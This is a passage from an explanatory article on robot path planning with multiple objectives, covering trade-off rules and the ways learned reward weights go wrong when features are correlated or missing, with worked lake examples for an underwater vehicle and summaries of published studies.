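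Their abstract reports a speed-up of one to two orders of magnitude. In the tests, it ranged from 4.5 times on a large maze (9.1 seconds instead of 41.4) to about 380 times for a robot arm in a kitchen (2.7 seconds instead of 17 minutes). In the larger problems, the plans were on average 0.7% to 2.7% worse than the best ones. An AUV operator on deck could easily wait several seconds for a plan, so computing time is no longer a strong reason to avoid the rule.

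A better reason is that the new rule's weights are not rates of exchange, so an engineer cannot reuse weights learned from corrections or driven routes. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora leave learning a person's preferences in this form to future work. The rule also depends almost entirely on the worst shortfall. With weights of 1 and 7, it would reject a large gain in depth that came with a slightly larger shortfall in coldness, even though many operators would accept that trade. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) notes that weighted sums also remain popular because they are simple.

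### Three simpler remedies

The most direct remedy is to show the operator the available trade-offs before launch. A scientist who sees the scores of A, B, C and E on a map can pick one without anyone having to decide whether the priorities form a weighted sum. Botros, Wilde and colleagues look for a small set of weights whose plans come close to the best plan for any other weights, which would keep the list short. Their method uses weighted sums, so it would still leave out E. The planner in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) keeps all the paths that no other path beats and improves them together in a single search, so it can include paths like E.

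This remedy needs a map and an operator with time to look at the range of available trade-offs. The lake trial had both, but under an unmapped ice shelf the operator can't see that range in advance, so the robot needs a built-in rule for choosing a path.

One such rule is a minimum level. The operator might ask for the coldest path with a depth score of at least 7. That excludes C, and E is the coldest of the rest. Such limits are easy for people to state and suit safety especially well. But a path with a depth score of 6.99 fails no matter how cold it is. A limit that works in one lake may also be impossible to meet in another, so the robot needs instructions for that case. To explore the whole range of trade-offs this way, the planner has to repeat the search with many limits, and Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora point out that the result depends on how closely spaced those limits are.

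Sometimes an operator doesn't want more or less of a feature but a particular value, such as a depth of 6 metres. A weighted sum can handle this if the features include both the average depth along the path and the average squared depth. For a depth x,

−(x − 6)² = −x² + 12x − 36

The −36 is the same for every path, so weights of −1 for squared depth and 12 for depth make the planner aim for 6 metres. The target is half the ratio of the depth weight to the squared-depth weight, ignoring the sign, and a program could learn it from corrections in the usual way. A path that stays at 6 metres scores −36 + 72 = 36. A path with half its length at 3 metres and half at 9 has the same average depth but scores −45 + 72 = 27. The method assumes that being too deep is as bad as being too shallow by the same amount and, as with the risk ceiling, that the engineer knows in advance that there is a target.

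A robot can learn to aim for a mix of features. In *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations*, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) trained a wheeled robot to balance efficiency, distance from a person and imitation of a demonstrated style. Training raises the weighted sum of rewards and reduces the angle between the vector of the user's preferences and the vector of rewards the robot expects.

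The angle alone would be a poor guide. In the lake, it would favour the path scoring (9, 0.92) over A for an operator with a learned ratio of 9.81. De Heuvel and colleagues reduce this risk by first adjusting the preferences to match what the robot has achieved for a few key preferences. Their method in effect estimates the achievable set before aiming for a mix.

### When a missed ratio matters

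On the 6-metre contour mission, the robot followed the contour as the operator wanted but still fell far short of the learned ratio, probably because the water along the contour was also close to the temperature in the other feature.

Suppose, for illustration, that each score is the share of samples close to its target. A route with 95% of its samples at the right depth and 88% at the right temperature has a depth-to-temperature ratio of 1.08. To reach 9.81 with the same depth score, the robot would need a route with only about 10% of its samples at the right temperature. The operator cared only about depth and had no reason to want so few samples at the right temperature.

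An unreachable ratio is harmless if the operator, after seeing all the available paths, would still choose the robot's. This is often true when the path misses the ratio because it has more of the less important feature than expected. The mission needs review when the path has too little of something the operator needs.

For example, a biologist might be looking for an organism that lives in deep, warm water. If a path's warmth score is 10 minus its cold score, path A scores 9 for depth and 2.5 for warmth. A path along the shore might score 2 for depth and 7 for warmth. The planner takes path A if r is above about 0.64 and the shore path if it is below. Neither path goes where the organism lives, so changing the weights doesn't help.

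The planner always returns the best available path, even if it is poor, so its output doesn't indicate when no path offers the desired trade-off. The operator can catch the problem by deciding before launch what depth and warmth the samples need, then checking the plan against those requirements. If no path meets them, the biologist needs a different lake, season, or research question.

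## When correlated features teach the wrong weights

In the previous section, the robot had the right weights, but no path offered the mix its operator wanted. Correlation can also cause problems earlier, while the robot is learning the weights. If two features always rise and fall together in the examples, the examples cannot show which one the operator cares about.

Suppose an operator teaches a robot in lakes where every path's coldness score equals its depth score. A path that scores 4 on both has a utility of 12 whether the weights for depth and coldness are (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1.5, 1.5). Every pair of weights that adds up to 3 gives a given training path the same utility, so all these pairs explain the operator's choices equally well. The robot then moves to a new lake, where cold springs feed the shallows, and has to choose between two paths.

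| Path | Depth, cold | U with (3, 0) | U with (0, 3) | U with (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8, 3 | **24** | 9 | 16.5 |
| Q | 5, 6 | 15 | **18** | 16.5 |

The robot takes path P with weights (3, 0) and path Q with weights (0, 3), and the paths tie with weights (1.5, 1.5). If the operator cares only about depth and the robot has learned (0, 3), the operator loses 9 units of utility.

More examples from the old lakes wouldn't help. Every correction there changes both features by the same amount, so the coactive update moves both weights equally and never changes the difference between them. A robot that starts from (0, 0) ends up with equal weights. One that starts from (2, 0) keeps the depth weight 2 above the cold weight, whatever the operator wants. A penalty on large weights, as in maximum-margin planning, favours (1.5, 1.5), because that pair has the smallest length as a vector.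 In each case the algorithm determines the difference between the weights, so that difference isn't evidence of the operator's priorities.

In the old lakes the mistake does no harm, because all these weights lead to the same paths. Researchers can't detect it there either, even by testing the weights on operator choices they held back, because the wrong weights predict those choices as well as the right ones do.

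### A feature the robot doesn't have

If the robot has no feature for something the operator cares about, it may mistakenly give weight to a known feature that correlates with it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) observed this with a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. They were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop, but none for distance from the person.

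From one starting position, the learning program found no good explanation for what people did. From another, some demonstrations also kept the arm well clear of the laptop, and the program inferred from one of them, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people moved the arm along the shortest route around their own bodies and ignored the laptop, which made the result uncertain. Using all 12 demonstrations, the program rated the laptop explanation slightly above the others, but with less confidence than when people really were avoiding the laptop. The program ran after the session, so the mistake never affected the arm's movements.

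Confidence here means β, the measure of consistency in the choice model. Bobu and colleagues estimate β together with the weights, and they fix the length of the weight vector at 1 so that values of β are comparable. If no weights fit a person's behaviour well, the best explanation is that the person acts almost at random, so the estimate of β is low.

This check can fail when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. Suppose an operator who is avoiding unmapped fishing nets makes 10 choices between two paths. One path is always 1 unit deeper, and depth is the only difference in the robot's model. If the nets lie at all depths, the operator might take the deeper path 6 times, and the best-fitting β is ln(6/4), or about 0.4. If nearly all the nets are in shallow water, the operator might take the deeper path 9 times, and β rises to ln(9/1), or about 2.2. The operator then appears to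 prefer deep water consistently, and the fit gives little sign that a feature is missing. At a site with nets in deep water, the robot would steer into them.

A low β can have other causes too. In another test, people had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot did have a feature for that. But the feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the ideal movement went straight down and then slid along just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and one demonstration wasn't enough for the program to infer with confidence what they wanted. It found the right weights only when it used all 12 demonstrations. A low β doesn't show whether the features, the operator's skill or the engineer's definition of a feature is at fault, so it is a reason to ask the operator about the cause.

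Bobu and colleagues also tested the idea on corrections, with 12 people who pushed a moving robot arm. The program rated each push by how much effort it wasted. Someone who twists a cup upright may also change its height by accident, but a straight push would have changed the height with less force, so the person was probably not trying to change it. The program mostly ignored such pushes. This led to significantly lower regret than treating every push as meaningful when people were correcting something outside the robot's features, and made no significant difference when they were correcting one of those features. An operator who drags waypoints across a screen exerts no comparable force, so a route planner would need another measure of effort, perhaps the number of waypoints moved.

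### Teaching the missing feature

Once people know that a feature is missing, they can teach it to the robot separately. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) does this with "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, a person places the robot's arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable. The person doesn't give the feature numerical values, because people are unreliable at estimating them. The method assumes that every trace starts where the feature is strongest and that the feature never gets stronger after that. A trace with 20 recorded positions therefore provides 190 pairs to learn from, and in each pair the feature is at least as strong at the earlier position as at the later one.

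A program fits a function to the traces and adds it to the robot's features. The robot then learns the new feature's weight from demonstrations or corrections, as usual. On a real arm, the learned features closely resembled the true ones, and the resulting rewards worked better in new situations than those from a network that learned features and preferences at once. Non-experts could also teach useful features, though the pandemic meant that this was tested in a simulator. The advantage over the network was less clear when the robot had to learn every feature from the non-experts' traces.

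An AUV operator could draw similar traces on a chart, starting at a net and moving away from it. This would work only if the robot's data include the positions of the nets, since a robot can't learn to compute a feature from information it doesn't have.

The missing feature also has to be detected. In the version that learns from corrections, the robot asks for traces when it detects that its features don't explain what the person is doing. If distance from the laptop seems to explain all the corrections, the robot won't ask for traces.

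### Right about the comparisons, wrong about the task

An operator may spot a suspicious weight in a short list. A neural network that builds its own features from raw measurements has many more chances to pick up a coincidence, and it has no such list to check. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem, and it used three simulated robot tasks. For each task, a program answered 52,326 comparisons according to a known true reward. A network learned a reward from the answers, and the robot then trained to maximize this learned reward.

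| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward scored the failing behaviour above the successful one, so poor training of the robot can't explain these failures. In the reaching task, the failing behaviour scored 45.0, while the behaviour trained on the true reward scored 3.4. The failing arm simply spun very fast, an extreme form of the fast movement that had gone along with slightly higher reward in the training examples.

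In nearly all the examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards usually brought it closer to the mouth. The network therefore rewarded backward movement, including after the spoon had passed the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

The 52,326 comparisons probably came from only 324 different paths, since 324 paths form exactly that many pairs. The data were therefore less varied than they look. Asking about more pairs of the same paths teaches a robot little about situations that occur in none of them.

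Leaving out a feature was especially damaging. In a separate test of the feeding task, the success rate was 97% when the reward network had information about the food and 4% when it didn't. The network needed that information to learn what people were judging, since a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can look sound but work poorly for training new agents. In a simulated running task, they trained one agent alongside the reward and then trained new agents from scratch on the finished reward. The more practice the first agent had between rounds of data collection, the better it ran and the worse the new agents did. Its examples had become almost uniformly good, so the reward probably contained little information about how to get from bad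 running to good. An engineer who gives weights learned from good routes to a different planner may run a similar risk.

### Why a low error is not enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this combination of low error and high regret an "error-regret mismatch". They prove that a sufficiently low average error on test data guarantees low worst-case regret, but that for any fixed average error, some realistic datasets allow the mismatch.

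In the lake example, the average error can be small even when the operator's loss is large. Suppose the operator's weights are (3, 0), the robot has learned (0, 3), and an engineer tests the learned utility on 1,000 paths. Depth and coldness are equal on every path except P and Q. The learned utility is off by 15 for P, by 3 for Q and by 0 for the rest, so the average error is 0.018. In the new lake the robot still takes Q, and the operator still loses 9. If the test included a million paths, with depth and coldness equal on all but P and Q, the average error would be a thousand times smaller and the loss would be the same.

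A low average error protects the operator only if it is low enough to rule out a serious mistake on even the rarest paths. How low it must be depends on how rare those paths are, which the engineer usually doesn't know.

Fluri and colleagues identify the main cause as the shift in data that occurs when a program optimizes the learned reward. A test set contains whatever paths someone happened to collect, but a planner searches for the path with the highest score, and a path can score highly because the learned reward overestimates its value. Similar problems persist with common techniques for keeping a policy close to familiar behaviour. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's results on failed transfer suggest measuring a field robot's regret at new sites, and the theorem is a further reason to do so.

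### Asking people for their reasons

Work since late 2025 has tried to remove the ambiguity by having people say what matters. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward on comparisons in which a simulated arm should pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red and the smaller always blue. The learned reward was right for 98% of new pairs with the same colours but only 54% after the colours were swapped. When it learned from camera images, accuracy with swapped colours fell to 17%, so it was mostly choosing by colour.

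Their method adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". The program splits its description of each movement into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the reward so that the matching part accounts for the choice. In the lake example, "because it's deeper" would make the program adjust only the depth weight. With reasons, accuracy after the colour swap rose to 82%, and it was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons included a reason.

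Some of the gain came from a second task, in which the larger cube was blue. Training on both tasks without any reasons gave 60%, so that is the fairer baseline for the 82%. The reasons also all came from a program and were always correct, but a scientist might say "it's deeper" out of habit when they actually liked the cold water.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses the cup, person and laptop again, this time with spoken-style instructions such as "Stay away from my laptop". A language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the instruction. During training, the program randomly changes the other numbers and penalizes the reward function if its output changes as a result. This works better than deleting the unmarked numbers because a wrong mark does less damage.

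On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, regret was 45% lower than with a method that used the instructions without marking anything. With perfect marks it was 59% lower, so the language model's errors reduced the benefit. If a person says only "Stay away", another language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. In simulation, its suggestions included the right reading 76% of the time. But when a demonstration avoids several things at once, the model should return every possible reading, so the original ambiguity remains.

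An AUV operator can give reasons by adding a few words while teaching the robot on deck, which requires no contact during the dive, but the reasons help only with what the operator thinks to mention.

### Finding examples that separate the features

The most direct remedy is to teach the robot in a lake where deep water is sometimes warm and shallow water sometimes cold. Such a lake may be far away or unmapped. If the operator teaches the weights by correcting routes on a map, an engineer can instead draw artificial maps on which depth and temperature vary independently. This takes some of the operator's time before the mission but doesn't require a dive. However, the engineer has to know which features to separate, so artificial maps won't uncover the missing nets.

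If the examples include a few exceptions to the correlation, the robot can learn more from them when they count for more in training. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, each movement mostly occurred with one background colour. A method called Cupid traced the robot's failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background, and after the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. Another method wrongly attributed the failures to the book on top. The robot was learning a policy, but the same approach should help a robot learn an operator's weights. Rebalancing can't help if every example fits the correlation.

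Well-chosen questions can also separate the features. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) and asks about two paths from a lake where the depth and cold scores are nearly equal. One path is 0.1 deeper and the other is 0.1 colder. With β = 1, an operator who cares only about depth picks the deeper path 57% of the time, and one who cares only about coldness picks it 43% of the time. The robot would need about 67 such answers, on average, to favour the right weights by 20 to 1. One answer about P and Q would favour the right weights by about 8,000 to 1.

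The usual rules for choosing questions don't reliably find such pairs. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested these rules on six small simulated tasks with misleading clues. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and calms when it stops, so a program may learn to reward calm water instead of reaching the goal, and the agent can then earn reward by standing still anywhere.

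Choosing questions by expected information, or by how many candidate weights an answer would rule out, was often no better than the standard method, which doesn't choose questions this way. Chen and colleagues had more success with a method that sorts paths into one ranked list, so placing a new path shows how it compares with all the others. The method had the best average result on five of the six tasks, but the evidence is weak because each task had only five runs.

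All these methods chose from paths that someone had already recorded. If none of the available pairs separates two features, no rule for choosing pairs can separate them either. A planner with artificial maps can construct the pairs it needs, but this again takes the operator's time before the dive.

### Keeping several sets of weights

Even after good questions, the examples may fit several sets of weights. The robot can keep them all and plan a path through the new lake with each one. If the paths are the same, the ambiguity doesn't matter there. Otherwise, the robot can look for a compromise.

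Suppose the new lake also has a path R, with a depth score of 6.5 and a cold score of 4.5. The table shows how far each path falls short of the best path under the operator's true weights.

| Path | Loss if (3, 0) is right | Loss if (0, 3) is right | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Q | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| R | 4.5 | 4.5 | **4.5** |

A robot that minimizes its largest possible loss takes R. This halves the worst outcome, but the operator loses 4.5 with either set of weights. A robot that is out of contact may have to accept that loss because it can't find out which weights are right.

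Comparing losses is safer than comparing the lowest utility each path could have. The lowest utility is 9 for P, 15 for Q and 13.5 for R, so Q ranks first. If an engineer adds 10 to every cold score, the lowest utilities become 24, 15 and 19.5, and P ranks first, even though neither the lake nor the losses have changed.

In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) noticed that neural networks trained on the same expert driving could learn meaningfully different costs. They therefore trained 16 networks on about an hour of driving and combined their cost predictions for each map cell using conditional value at risk, the measure TravSUITE later used. Changing the level of caution changed how their full-scale all-terrain vehicle handled slopes and tall grass.

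In trials on a 1.6-kilometre course, the method needed 57% fewer interventions than a map based on the shape of the terrain. That map used no learned costs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping 16 networks instead of one.

Combining the penalties cell by cell can also make the robot too cautious. If one set of weights penalizes shallow water and another penalizes warm water, the combined map applies both penalties to a path that crosses some of each, even though neither set alone would penalize more than half of the path.

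Averaging several reward networks can also help where data are scarce. In a small grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that a single network sometimes gave high scores to places with hardly any data, and new agents went there. Averaging five networks reduced these false high scores, and the new agents did at least as well as the original ones.

This only works if the sets of weights differ. If 16 copies of the coactive program all start from (0, 0) and learn in the old lakes, all 16 will learn equal weights for depth and coldness, so their agreement won't be evidence that a path is good. An engineer should start them from different guesses or search for the most different weights that still fit the examples, though this takes more planning time. Even then, all the sets can lead to the same path through fishing nets if none of them includes a feature for nets.

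### Asking when the weights disagree

When different weights lead to different paths, the robot can ask the operator. Before launch, if the team has a map of the new lake, the planner can find P and Q, and the operator can choose between them in a minute.

During a dive, an AUV may be unable to send the same question. Jamieson and colleagues, whose exploring robot sends pictures to a scientist, did not count the energy or time each question takes. Even when a real AUV has a slow link, it uses energy to transmit a picture and has to keep moving or wait while the scientist decides.

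Some AUVs could surface and radio for instructions, but this takes time and might put them in the path of a ship. An AUV under an ice shelf can't surface, so the team has to decide before launch whether it should take the compromise path or turn back when its weights favor different paths.
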